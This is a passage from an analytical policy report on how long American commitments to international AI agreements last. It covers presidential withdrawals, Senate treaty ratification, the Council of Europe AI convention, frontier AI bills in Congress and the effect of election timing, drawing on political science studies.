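| Return to UNESCO, 2023 | Biden | Announced an exit, effective 31 December 2026 |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | Biden | Left its status unclear |
| UN plan for an AI panel and dialogue, 2024 | Biden | Let the founding resolution pass, then voted against the panel's members |
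| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Biden | Stayed in, while Britain took over coordination |

The commitments in the table that needed regular money or staff from Washington were the most vulnerable to a change of president. Adhering to the OECD principles takes almost no money or staff, which may be why they have outlasted two such changes.

### The withdrawals of January 2026

Trump's memorandum *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, lists 66 bodies for withdrawal, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. For the UN bodies, Trump defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. He left the review open, so more bodies could be added.

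None of the 66 deals mainly with AI. Three of the non-UN bodies work on related subjects. The Freedom Online Coalition is a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise helps countries improve their cybersecurity, and the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats studies cyberattacks and disinformation, among other things. Among the UN bodies on the list, the Department of Economic and Social Affairs houses the secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, and the UN University publishes research on AI policy. The list does not include the OECD, the International Telecommunication Union (a UN agency), or the UN's AI panel and dialogue.

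*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) argues that the withdrawal list is less sweeping than its length suggests. It includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Most of the others outside the UN are forums, coalitions or funds. Two of the UN bodies, the UN University and a coordinating board of agency heads, have no member states, so no country can withdraw from them. The UN University, which published this analysis, had an interest in the subject, but readers can check these points against the list.

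Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see an à la carte approach, in which the United States leaves bodies where it has little influence and stays in those where it has a lot, such as the Security Council and the World Bank. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026), a legal commentary, called the symbolic effect of the withdrawals obvious and the practical effect harder to measure, because the administration had already disengaged from some of the bodies.

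Trump also listed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992. Senate approval therefore does not protect an Article II treaty from a president who claims the power to leave it by memorandum.

### Why party is a poor guide

Biden, the only Democratic president between 2019 and 2026, agreed to all ten of the multilateral AI documents he faced. Trump, the only Republican, agreed to seven of ten across his two administrations. Predicting that Democrats join and Republicans refuse would be correct in 13 of the 20 cases, compared with 17 for predicting that the United States always joins.

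All three refusals came under a Republican president. The chance of that happening at random is about 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for all three falling after January 2025, so the start of Trump's second term is a sharper dividing line than party.

The OECD principles are the hardest case to explain by party. They call for AI that respects human rights and supports inclusive growth and sustainable development, much like the passages in the Paris statement that American negotiators reportedly objected to. Trump's first administration joined them anyway, and Kratsios, already a White House technology adviser, spoke in support of them in Paris in May 2019. Less than six years later, Trump rejected similar wording, with Kratsios again advising him.

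By then, AI had become a large industry and the main field of competition with China, and the Paris statement, unlike the OECD principles, endorsed a UN process. Two cases are too few to show which change mattered most, but the United States signed a text without the UN clause in New Delhi, which is some evidence that the clause mattered.

American membership of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has followed the president's party only since 2017. Ronald Reagan's administration announced in 1983 that it was leaving. Bill Clinton, a Democrat, did not rejoin in eight years as president, but George W. Bush, a Republican, did in 2003, partly to win international support for the war in Iraq. Since 2017, Trump has left, Biden has rejoined and Trump is leaving again. The United States has also left and rejoined the Paris climate agreement as the White House changed hands.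 AI declarations may follow the same course, but so far only one transfer of power between the parties, in January 2025, has happened with more than two of them in place.

### How long American agreements last

A partner could try to protect itself by insisting on a stronger legal form. Nyarko provides the fullest evidence on whether this would help. He studied 7,966 agreements that the United States signed and ratified between 1982 and 2012, using the State Department's annual list of treaties in force and an accompanying guide that shows when an agreement dropped off the list. He identified the Article II treaties, which made up 5 percent of the total, by their Senate document numbers. A fifth of all the agreements had ended by the close of the study.

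Comparing average lifespans would be misleading, because most of the agreements were still in force and nobody knows how long they will last. Nyarko therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients outlive a trial. His main model, a Cox regression, estimates the risk that an agreement still in force will end at a given age:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at age t. A characteristic x, such as being a treaty, multiplies that risk by the same factor at every age. If β is negative, the characteristic lowers the risk.

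The treaty coefficient was negative in every version of the model. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed, the subject, the partner country, divided government and the share of Senate seats held by the president's party. In one version he replaced the seat share with a score for how easily the president could pass legislation. The score multiplies each party's seats by how consistently its members vote together, then subtracts the opposition's result from that of the president's party.

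Nyarko also split the agreements by this score. A treaty's risk of ending was 73 percent lower than an executive agreement's when the president was weak in the Senate (coefficient −1.32) and 69 percent lower when he was strong (−1.17). Signalling theory predicts a larger effect for weak presidents, since a treaty takes them more effort. But the difference is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

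For a typical agreement made in 1982, he puts the probability of ending by 2012 at 15 percent for a treaty and 50 percent for an executive agreement. These figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time, rather than probabilities. The formula 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, converts them to probabilities of 14 and 39 percent, close to the 14 and 40 percent he reports from his survival curves. Either way, executive agreements were about three times as likely to end by 2012.

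Nyarko could not separate sole executive agreements from those that Congress had authorised. Earlier studies estimated that sole agreements made up 5 or 6 percent of the total. He assumed that these were the shortest-lived and removed up to a tenth of the data accordingly. Treaties still lasted longer.

### Whether the treaty form is the cause

Treaties may last longer because presidents use them for agreements that would have lasted anyway. Nyarko's controls cannot rule this out, and two critics explain how it might happen.

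Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that Nyarko's analysis leaves out how long the parties meant an agreement to last. The United States and Taiwan made four agreements on sales of surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would count the end of each agreement as a failure, although the cooperation continued. Koremenos also examined 76 agreements involving the United States, from a random sample of 234 in the UN's treaty collection. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have a fixed end date.

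Swaine (2019) adds in *Samsons or Methuselahs?* that the State Department's list does not show why an agreement ended. The other country may have left, or both sides may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Governments can also ignore an agreement for decades while it stays on the list. The president does not always choose an agreement's form, either. Before the 2002 nuclear reductions treaty with Russia, the United States proposed parallel nonbinding pledges. Russia demanded binding commitments, and American senators then insisted on a treaty.

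These objections do not refute Nyarko's main finding that American treaties last longer than executive agreements, but they weaken the inference that a partner can make an AI deal more durable by asking for a treaty. AI also changes quickly, which by Koremenos's reasoning favours short, renewable agreements.

The study also contains no nonbinding instruments, though nearly every AI agreement the United States has joined is nonbinding. Nyarko controlled for the president who signed an agreement but did not test what happened when a successor from the other party took office.

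### Why states leave international organisations

Research on exits from international organisations relates more closely to changes of administration. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 488 exits since 1914, about four-fifths of them voluntary withdrawals and the rest suspensions. The 387 withdrawals up to 2022 amount to three to four a year across all countries, and the rate has not risen recently.

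States are more likely to leave international organizations when their preferences have diverged from those of other members or when their relative power is declining. They mostly use withdrawal to bargain for changes after other methods have failed, and by some calculations they carry out only about one in ten threats to leave. In 2018 Trump threatened to withdraw the United States from the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, but kept the country in after winning lower costs.

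A change of leader is not among the main causes identified for countries' withdrawals from international organisations. Populism and nationalism are not consistent causes either, though the political scientist Seung-Whan Choi found in 2022 that nationalism matters. Domestic politics plays a clearer part in decisions to return. About half of the countries that withdrew later came back, often after their politics or the organisation had changed.

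An average across 198 countries can hide a strong effect in one of them. Trump's first administration announced that the United States would leave the World Health Organization, Biden cancelled the withdrawal before it took effect, and Trump then completed a second withdrawal. Here, as with UNESCO since 2017, the change of president is the obvious explanation. Preferences matter too, but in the United States they can change greatly in a single election.

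The effect of an American exit on an AI body is hard to predict. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) found that withdrawals do not generally cause organisations to end. A founding member's departure can hasten an organisation's end, whereas an economically powerful member's departure seems to help it survive, often through reform or the member's return. The United States is both a founder of the safety-institute network and its largest economy, so the two findings suggest opposite outcomes. They also apply only by analogy, because the data cover formal, treaty-based organisations, and the network is not one.

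### Judging an American signature

A government can treat an American signature on an AI declaration as good evidence of what the current president wants, but as weak evidence of what he would do to keep the promise, because signing has almost no downside for him at home. A refusal may reveal more, since the president chose it despite irritating the host and other partners.

Trump's term ends in January 2029. The presidency changed party at six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024, so a partner should plan for a successor with different views and consider whether that successor would have his or her own reasons to want the same thing. Work on the dangers of the most advanced models has continued through one change of party, from Biden to Trump, though in a narrower form, while support for the UN's role has ended. The Trump administration still helps poorer countries, but it let several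 of Biden's schemes lapse and now offers financing and technical volunteers to countries that adopt American AI.

An investment already made is also harder to reverse than a plan. In December 2024 an American development finance agency invested $90 million in Cassava Technologies, an African technology company, alongside Google and a Finnish investor. Okolo could still cite the deal as a model in January 2026, after the research agenda had stopped.

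Okolo argues that countries building up their AI industries need partnerships lasting decades, and a president alone cannot guarantee one. Some governments are spreading the risk. Malaysia, for example, has expressed interest in working with both the United States and China. Another option is a short-term agreement that takes effect quickly and expires before January 2029, so that a partner would have to trust only the president who signed it.

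## Senate approval and divided government

A president who wants an AI agreement to outlast his term can ask the Senate to approve it as an Article II treaty. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, so divided government returns in January 2027, and Trump would then be seeking approval from a Democratic Senate. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats, for a final count of 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). In the House, they lead by at least 259 to 173 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

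### The votes a treaty needs

If all 100 senators vote, Trump would need every Republican and 23 Democrats to reach 67. In the outgoing Senate, which has 53 Republicans, 14 Democrats would have been enough. He would need another Democrat for each Republican who voted no. Some Republicans probably would vote no, since the administration has spent two years telling them that global governance of AI is a threat.

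Absences help the president slightly. If six Democrats stayed away, the threshold would fall to 63, and he would need 19 Democrats instead of 23.

The same text would be easier to pass as a congressional-executive agreement. Sixteen Senate Democrats voting with the Republicans would be enough to end a filibuster, though the president would also need at least 42 Democrats in the House.

### Who can stop a treaty

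Thirty-four senators can defeat a treaty in a full Senate. The chair of the Foreign Relations Committee can stop it earlier by never holding a hearing, and the majority leader can decline to schedule a vote. A few determined opponents can also prolong the debate until the leader gives up.

All of these obstacles appeared in the fight over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions. Bill Clinton signed it in 1996 and sent it to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the conservative Republican who chaired the committee, refused to take it up for two years because he wanted the Senate to deal first with other agreements that he hoped to defeat. Democrats campaigned for a vote, and in autumn 1999 the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered one at short notice. Supporters found they were far short of the votes they needed. Sixty-two senators signed a letter asking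 for a delay, but a handful of conservatives refused. On 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 senators voting for it, 51 against and one "present".

Barack Obama signed the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2009. The Senate's Democratic majority supported it, and the Foreign Relations Committee, chaired by John Kerry, endorsed it in 2012. Opponents argued that a UN committee might interfere with parents who taught their children at home, although American law already met most of the treaty's standards. The treaty failed that December by a vote of 61 to 38, five short of the 66 votes needed for a two-thirds majority.

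The nuclear test ban treaty lacked even a simple majority in the Senate, so it would also have failed as a congressional-executive agreement. The disabilities convention fell short of the two-thirds needed for a treaty but had enough votes to overcome a filibuster, so it could have passed the Senate as a congressional-executive agreement. The Republican House of the time would also have had to approve it.

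Other treaties never come to a vote in the full Senate. Democratic and Republican committee chairs supported both the Rotterdam Convention on trade in hazardous chemicals and the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants, and the committee sent both to the full Senate, where they stalled. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who had chaired the committee, said in 2009 that leaders of both parties avoided forcing votes on treaties because the debates would take time from matters with "greater domestic political appeal".

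In a 2009 book on treaty politics, the political scientists Glen Krutz and Jeffrey Peake scored senators from liberal to conservative by their voting records. They found that a third of the Senate and the committee chair could each block a treaty, depending on how far the treaty was from their views. Conservative chairs delayed treaties. Treaties also took longer when the president's party held more seats, which Krutz and Peake could not explain.

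### Treaties compete with other business

*An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015) explains treaty decisions by their opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative they displace. The Senate has little floor time left after its routine business, and a senator who objects to a quick vote can make a treaty take days, even if he has nowhere near the 33 allies he would need to defeat it. The majority leader then has to weigh the treaty against other uses of those days, usually a domestic bill that voters will notice. A State Department official who handled treaties told Kelley, "Treaties don't have a constituency."

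This reasoning predicts that treaties will move more slowly when a president has many allies in Congress, even though that is when they would be easiest to approve. Such a president can pass a lot of domestic legislation, so floor time and his own political effort are worth most to him then.

Kelley and Pevehouse assembled a list of 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed. The Senate's database contains only treaties that a president has sent it, so they also searched several other treaty collections and checked the result with State Department lawyers. Presidents had sent 320 of the 352 to the Senate, after an average of 1.8 years. The Senate took another two years on average to approve them, though one took 41 years. About three-quarters of the signed treaties eventually became binding on the United States.

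They then estimated how long each stage lasted with a Weibull model. Like Nyarko's Cox regression, it estimates a risk at each age, here the chance that a waiting treaty moves forward, but it also gives that risk a definite shape:

h(t) = λ × p × t^(p−1)

Here t is how long the treaty has been pending, λ depends on its characteristics and that year's politics, and p determines how its chance of advancing changes over time. If p is below 1, the treaty becomes less likely to advance the longer it is pending. The estimates of p were about 0.93 for transmittal and 0.90 for consent. At those values, a treaty that has been pending for ten years is 15 to 20 percent less likely to advance at any moment than an otherwise identical treaty that has been pending for one year. However, the evidence that p differs from 1 is weak.

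| Condition | Effect on transmittal by the president | Effect on consent by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| President's party holds more seats in Congress | Slower | No significant effect on its own |
| President has a higher approval rating | Slower | Not tested |
| Any year without a presidential election | No significant effect | Slower |
| Treaty needs implementing legislation | No significant effect | Slower |
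| More conservative committee chair | Slower | Slower |
| Democratic president | Faster | No significant effect |
| Human rights treaty | No significant effect | Much slower |

When the share of Congress held by the president's party rises from 35 to 50 percent, Kelley and Pevehouse's coefficient implies that he takes about 70 percent longer to send a treaty to the Senate. They put the increase in the median wait at nearly three years. A separate indicator for divided government had no significant effect on transmittal and did not change the estimate for the share of seats. In a simpler comparison, presidents sent the Senate treaties at a yearly rate of 20 percent when their party lacked a majority and 16 percent when it had one. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly 7 percent of the time.

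Treaties took longer in the Senate in years without a presidential election and when they needed implementing legislation. Kelley and Pevehouse estimate that each factor lengthened the wait by about 40 percent, or six years at the median, although exponentiating the coefficients gives roughly 50 percent. The six-year figure is for a hypothetical human rights treaty under a Republican president, which is why it exceeds the average wait of two years. Human rights treaties wait more than 15 years longer in the Senate than environmental ones.

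Implementing legislation also slowed the Senate more when the president was strong. The coefficients imply that it lengthened the Senate's work by about 13 percent when his party held 40 percent of the seats in Congress, by 64 percent at half the seats, and by 139 percent at 60 percent. This fits the theory well, because an implementing law must pass both houses and competes with the president's other bills, which matter more when he can pass them.

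### How far to trust the finding

The models cover 1967 to 2008. Since then, presidents have sent the Senate far fewer treaties, so the routine flow of treaties that the theory assumes has shrunk. New signatures were already declining before the data ended, and in 2008 the United States signed no multilateral treaties of this kind.

The evidence on presidential strength is also limited, despite the large sample. The transmittal model has 1,871 observations, one for each year that each treaty waited, but the share of seats held by the president's party changes mainly at elections. The period covers only 21 Congresses and eight presidents, so a few unusual Congresses or presidencies could produce much of the pattern.

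Kelley and Pevehouse checked several rival explanations. Presidents often turn to foreign policy in their second terms, when they also tend to have fewer allies in Congress, but controlling for second terms did not change the results. Presidents also did not send more treaties in their final year, as they might if they were thinking of their legacy. But Kelley and Pevehouse never measure floor time directly. They use the electoral calendar and the need for legislation to infer what a president gives up by pursuing a treaty, and both could slow a treaty for other reasons.

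The sample also leaves out agreements that presidents never signed, or concluded in another form, because they expected trouble in the Senate. Divided government may have most of its effect on these agreements. Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) makes the best-known case that divided government hinders cooperation. In her model, the further the legislature's preferences are from the executive's, the fewer deals both will accept, so leaders reach fewer agreements and those they reach suit the legislature better. Kelley and Pevehouse studied how fast signed treaties moved, so their result does not contradict hers.

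They do point to one area where divided government causes delay, the confirmation of the president's nominees. The Senate has to deal with a nomination when there is a vacancy, but it can put off a treaty indefinitely.

In 2027 the Republican share of seats in Congress will fall from about 51 to 41 percent. Their model unexpectedly predicts that this would shorten the time a president takes to send a treaty to the Senate by about 30 percent. But that estimate describes presidents who routinely sent treaties. Trump rarely sent any in his first term, and no published theory suggests that a Democratic Senate would make him more willing to send them.

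### The price of a treaty

Presidents can win some Senate votes by offering concessions, and some presidents may have to offer more than others. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), start from the saying that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could go to China. They argue that a dovish president can get the same kind of agreement approved as a hawkish one but has to make larger concessions.

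In their model, each country divides its resources between its military and everything else. A politician's satisfaction is

U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + f)

where m is the share his own country spends on its military, f is the share its rival spends, and γ measures how much he cares about the military balance. Hawks have a high γ. Suppose both countries spend 25 percent, and a treaty would cut the American share to 20 percent and the rival's to 15. The rival may comply or may cheat by staying at 25.

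| Politician | No treaty | Treaty, rival complies | Treaty, rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove (γ = 0.64) | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Hawk (γ = 1.44) | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.44 |

A hawkish president gains from a treaty only if the rival complies, while a dovish one gains either way because he already wanted to spend less. Senators know less than the president about whether the rival will comply, so they learn something about it when a hawk brings them a treaty but very little when a dove does.

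A dovish president can gain Senate support for a treaty by winning over a hawkish senator who knows the subject, such as a member of the Armed Services Committee. That senator's endorsement persuades colleagues even if they know the president made concessions to get it, provided the senator is hawkish enough that he would not endorse an unsafe treaty in exchange for those concessions. These are usually increases in military spending in areas the treaty does not cover.

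Kreps and her co-authors compare two pairs of arms treaties. Nixon and George W. Bush won approval for theirs easily. Jimmy Carter came close to winning approval of SALT II by offering higher defence spending, until a series of crises made the Soviet Union look too dangerous. Obama won approval of New START by agreeing to a major nuclear modernisation programme. Four treaties are a small sample, and the crises of Carter's last years would have hurt a hawkish president's treaty as well.

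If the theory carries over to AI, Trump could win Senate approval for a treaty with China more easily than a Democrat could. He has for years described AI as a race to win, so senators could reasonably conclude that he would not accept limits unless he expected China to comply with them.

In the Senate elected in 2026, the senator who casts the 67th vote for a treaty would be a Democrat. Many Democrats already favour limits on advanced AI, so they would need less convincing that restraint is safe. But in the model, the opposing party also benefits from denying the president a victory. Trump would have to offer Democrats enough to outweigh that benefit, and the obvious offer is federal AI legislation. A Democratic president after January 2029 would have to convince Republicans that restraint is safe, and might have to promise them more money for military AI.

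### The Council of Europe convention

Only one AI agreement has involved the treaty process, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 countries in which the United States is an observer, opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Biden administration signed that day, along with Britain, Israel, the European Union and several smaller European states.

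The convention obliges governments to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess and reduce risks, give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and report periodically to a conference of the parties. The same rules cover contractors acting for public authorities. For other private companies, each country may either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The convention does not cover national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

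American negotiators had wanted a lighter duty on private companies, and the choice largely met that demand. Kelley and Pevehouse describe this as a familiar American habit, in which negotiators win most of what they ask for and the United States then does not ratify.

Biden left office four and a half months after the signing without sending the convention to the Senate. Trump has shown no sign of sending it either. As far as the public record shows, he has not formally abandoned it, though he did abandon the Arms Trade Treaty, which Obama had signed, by notifying the UN in 2019 that the United States did not intend to join. Bush did the same in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Trump's January 2026 list of withdrawals included the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, but not the convention.

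The convention is therefore legally pending but dormant in practice. An American signature does not expire, so a later president could still send the convention to the Senate. The delay is not yet unusual, as the two years and three months since signature are only slightly longer than the average wait for transmittal in Kelley and Pevehouse's data. The Senate approved the Council of Europe's earlier convention on cybercrime in 2006, almost five years after the United States signed it in 2001.

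The Council of Europe's AI convention will be harder to approve than the cybercrime treaty because its title makes it a human rights treaty. Judging by Kelley and Pevehouse's coefficient, the Senate takes about four and a half times as long with human rights treaties as with environmental ones. Congress might also have to pass implementing legislation, depending on how the United States chose to treat private companies. Senators usually want several reservations to a human rights treaty, but the convention permits only one, which lets federal states limit their obligations on matters that belong to their constituent states.

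The 2026 election removes one of these obstacles, because a Democrat will chair the Foreign Relations Committee. But the committee cannot consider a treaty that the president does not send to the Senate.

### What a Democratic Congress can do

The new majorities will have more control over binding agreements than over declarations, which make up nearly all multilateral AI agreements so far. Congress cannot make Trump sign a declaration, attend a UN meeting or transmit a treaty to the Senate.

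An opposition majority in the Senate decides which measures reach the floor and can block the president's nominees, as CBS News' *Democrats win majority in the Senate, flipping control of upper chamber* (2026) explains. Those nominees include the diplomats and officials who would negotiate AI agreements. The majority can also leave a treaty without a vote, and either house can withhold implementing legislation. Congress must pass 12 spending bills a year, and Democrats could use them to forbid spending on an agreement or to fund American participation in one. Presidents of both parties have treated such instructions about diplomacy as advice when they thought them unconstitutional, so control over spending is more effective for stopping cooperation than for starting it.

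Committees can also demand documents and testimony. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, predicted so many subpoenas that "they are going to need to plant new forests" for the paper. It is less clear who will lead on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chuck Schumer remained Democratic leader on 1 December after a challenge from Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI.

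Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives even if no Democrats defected. A bill that Trump was willing to sign would need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Before the election, Trump told an interviewer that he would become "Mr. Veto" but added that "at some point we'll probably make deals", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026).

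AI is a plausible subject for such a deal. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found bipartisan support for several kinds of AI rules but described the scope and timing of any law as uncertain because of divided government. Members of both parties also want tighter export controls on AI chips.

### What the frontier AI bills offer other countries

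Members of Congress have written several bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models), but so far these have had little to do with other governments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

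Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, which has two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and his colleagues describe no provision in the three bills for negotiating with other countries.

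The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also present it as domestic law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Don Beyer calls the outline a roadmap to a safer future "for the country and the world". But the measures it lists are safety frameworks, incident reports and oversight of American laboratories.

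Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released an earlier draft, the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, in June 2026. Its last title did cover international cooperation on AI governance and American leadership on technical standards, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. LawAI, a legal research institute, highlighted section 411, which would direct the federal standards agency and the Energy Department to lead efforts to form "alliances or coalitions" with allied governments on AI research.

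The draft's sponsors divided it by subject because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the Science Committee had passed its parts in July but that none of them had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, kept the safety rules. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* lists the bill's contents as transparency requirements, independent audits, incident reporting, an emergency power and limits on state law. A foreign policy provision could still return in one of the other parts.

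Legislators similarly narrowed a proposal from inside the AI industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Representative George Whitesides and his co-sponsors wrote the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. An international pacing agreement would need that information, but the bill sets only a domestic task.

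Domestic laws could still make a later agreement easier to approve. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require testing of advanced models, and MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* argues that this requirement would make the United States more credible in international negotiations. MIRI, a research institute in California, has a stake in the argument because it wants governments to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. But other governments do have reason to doubt American promises about companies that no American law covers.

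A statute that placed federal evaluators inside AI companies would also remove one of the delays that Kelley and Pevehouse measured, because the United States could then promise to test its models without passing another law. An instruction to form coalitions, like section 411, might give a president grounds to claim that Congress had authorised an agreement in advance.

The SAFE AI Act would have limited effect during Trump's remaining two years because most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, four months before the next presidential election.

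## Election timing

The United States holds federal elections every two years, so every decision on an AI agreement falls within about a year of one. Leaders may put off a burdensome commitment until after the vote, or they may want a visible deal to show voters before it. An outgoing president may hurry to finish agreements. Foreign governments may wait for the result if they expect better terms from a new president.

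Elections can affect when a president signs an AI agreement in several ways. A president rushing to finish before leaving office would sign between the election and his last day, while one who wants an achievement to show voters would sign in the weeks before the vote. An agreement may also be delayed until after the election, either because the administration is cautious about signing or because foreign governments are waiting for the result. These last two explanations are harder to tell apart, because both predict a gap before the election, so distinguishing them requires evidence of which side delayed.

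### Environmental treaties before and after elections

In *When does cooperation win and why?*, Cazals and Sauquet (2013) tested whether leaders avoid costly commitments before an election. They studied how quickly 98 countries, including the United States, ratified 48 global environmental agreements between 1976 and 1999, counting only the years in which each country held competitive elections. They reasoned that such a treaty resembles a new tax, which governments seldom introduce just before an election. Industries that bear the cost can fund the opposition or cut jobs, and even small groups such as fishermen can cause disruption by blocking harbours.

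The study used a Cox regression, as Nyarko did, with a separate baseline for each treaty. It measured time in days rather than calendar years because, if a country votes on 5 January, most of that "election year" comes after the election. It then compared the ratification rate in the four half-years around each election with the rate during the rest of the term.

| Period | 23 OECD countries | 75 developing countries |
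|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months before | 15% higher, not significant | 8% higher, not significant |
| Last 6 months before | 9% higher, not significant | 36% higher |
| First 6 months after | 1% higher, not significant | 12% lower, not significant |
| 6 to 12 months after | 31% higher | 14% lower, not significant |

Leaders of the richer countries ratified more in the second half-year after elections, once new governments had settled in. They did not ratify less before elections, which the avoidance theory predicts they would. The evidence for the increase after elections is moderate. If elections had no effect, four independent tests would still produce at least one result at this level of significance about 19 percent of the time. The increase remained after controlling for economic growth and when using a different definition of democracy. The journal version, *How do elections affect international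 cooperation?*, uses 41 treaties and also reports substantial electoral cycles.

The pattern in developing countries is consistent with leaders seeking visible deals. Environmental treaties often impose fewer demands on poorer countries and can bring them aid or technology, so ratifying one can help a leader win votes.

New governing parties in OECD countries were slow to ratify treaties at first. Cazals and Sauquet describe their ratification rate in the first six months as 60 percent lower than the usual rate for those months. That usual rate was slightly above average in the same model, so combining the two coefficients (0.41 × 1.23) gives about half the rate later in the new party's term.

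These results carry over to the United States only in part. Of the 23 OECD countries, 20 had parliamentary or mixed systems, in which one election usually decides both who governs and who controls the legislature. In an American presidential election, voters fill every House seat but only about a third of the Senate, the only chamber that votes on treaties. In Kelley and Pevehouse's American data, the Senate also approved treaties faster in presidential election years, the opposite of what caution before a vote would produce.

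The slow start after a new party takes office may apply better to AI agreements, since every new administration has to fill posts and review what it inherited. Trump refused the Paris statement in his first month back in office, then joined the G7 statement in June 2025 and let the UN resolution pass in August. But he refused two more documents in February 2026, more than a year into his term.

### Legislators close to re-election

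*Policymakers' Horizon and Trade Reforms* (Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi, 2014) examines 29 final votes in the US Congress on major bills to liberalise trade between 1973 and 2005. Senators serve six years and a third of them face election every two years, so senators voting on the same bill are at different distances from their next election. Because the calendar sets those distances, comparing the senators' votes is close to an experiment.

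Senators in the last two years of their terms were about 10 percentage points less likely than other senators to support a trade bill. They voted much like members of the House, who always face an election within two years. Individual senators also became less likely to support trade bills as their elections approached. Hillary Clinton, for example, voted for four trade bills in the first four years of her first term and against two in the last two years.

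Senators who were retiring or held safe seats showed no such effect, which suggests that the wish for re-election causes it. The evidence on safe seats is thin because Conconi and colleagues counted a seat as safe only if the senator had won by more than 60 points, which was true of only 4.9 percent of their observations.

These findings fit a system with a separately elected Senate, but they imply that the submission date mainly affects which senators are cautious and has little effect on the total vote. At any time, about 33 senators are in the last two years of their terms. If each is 10 percentage points less likely to support an agreement, it loses about three votes on average, whether or not the president submits it in an election year.

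Three Senate votes could still decide a treaty, but election timing may not affect votes on AI agreements the way it affects votes on trade. Trade bills threaten jobs in particular places, so opposing them is often safer before an election. An agreement that restrained AI companies might be popular, which would give senators near an election more reason to support it. A compute agreement that cut a local chipmaker's sales would be more like a trade bill.

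The results for retiring senators are also relevant to presidents. Trump cannot run again, and Biden had withdrawn from the 2024 race by the time his administration signed the Council of Europe convention. Neither had his own re-election to consider, although both still had reason to care about their parties' candidates.

### Delays and softer terms before a vote

Kleine and Minaudier (2019) argue in *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty* that elections can also delay talks because leaders in a close race prefer to stay vague, since a clear position abroad might contradict what they are telling voters at home. Talks can stall this way even when the subject is unimportant to voters.

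One study followed 14,396 proposals for European Union laws from 1976 to 2006, a period with 139 national elections. In the 60 days before a close election in a large member state, governments were 59 percent less likely to adopt a newly introduced proposal on any given day. The reduction shrank with a proposal's age, to 36 percent at 100 days, which is near the median time to adoption, and 25 percent at 500 days.

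About half of the elections were early ones, which governments can call when it suits them or have to hold after they collapse. Kleine and Minaudier excluded these and got similar results, so the finding should apply to countries with fixed election dates. But the EU eventually resolves nearly all its proposals, so their evidence concerns delay and cannot show that elections prevent agreements. EU governments also negotiate constantly over binding laws, whereas the United States usually decides whether to endorse a finished AI declaration on a date the host has chosen.

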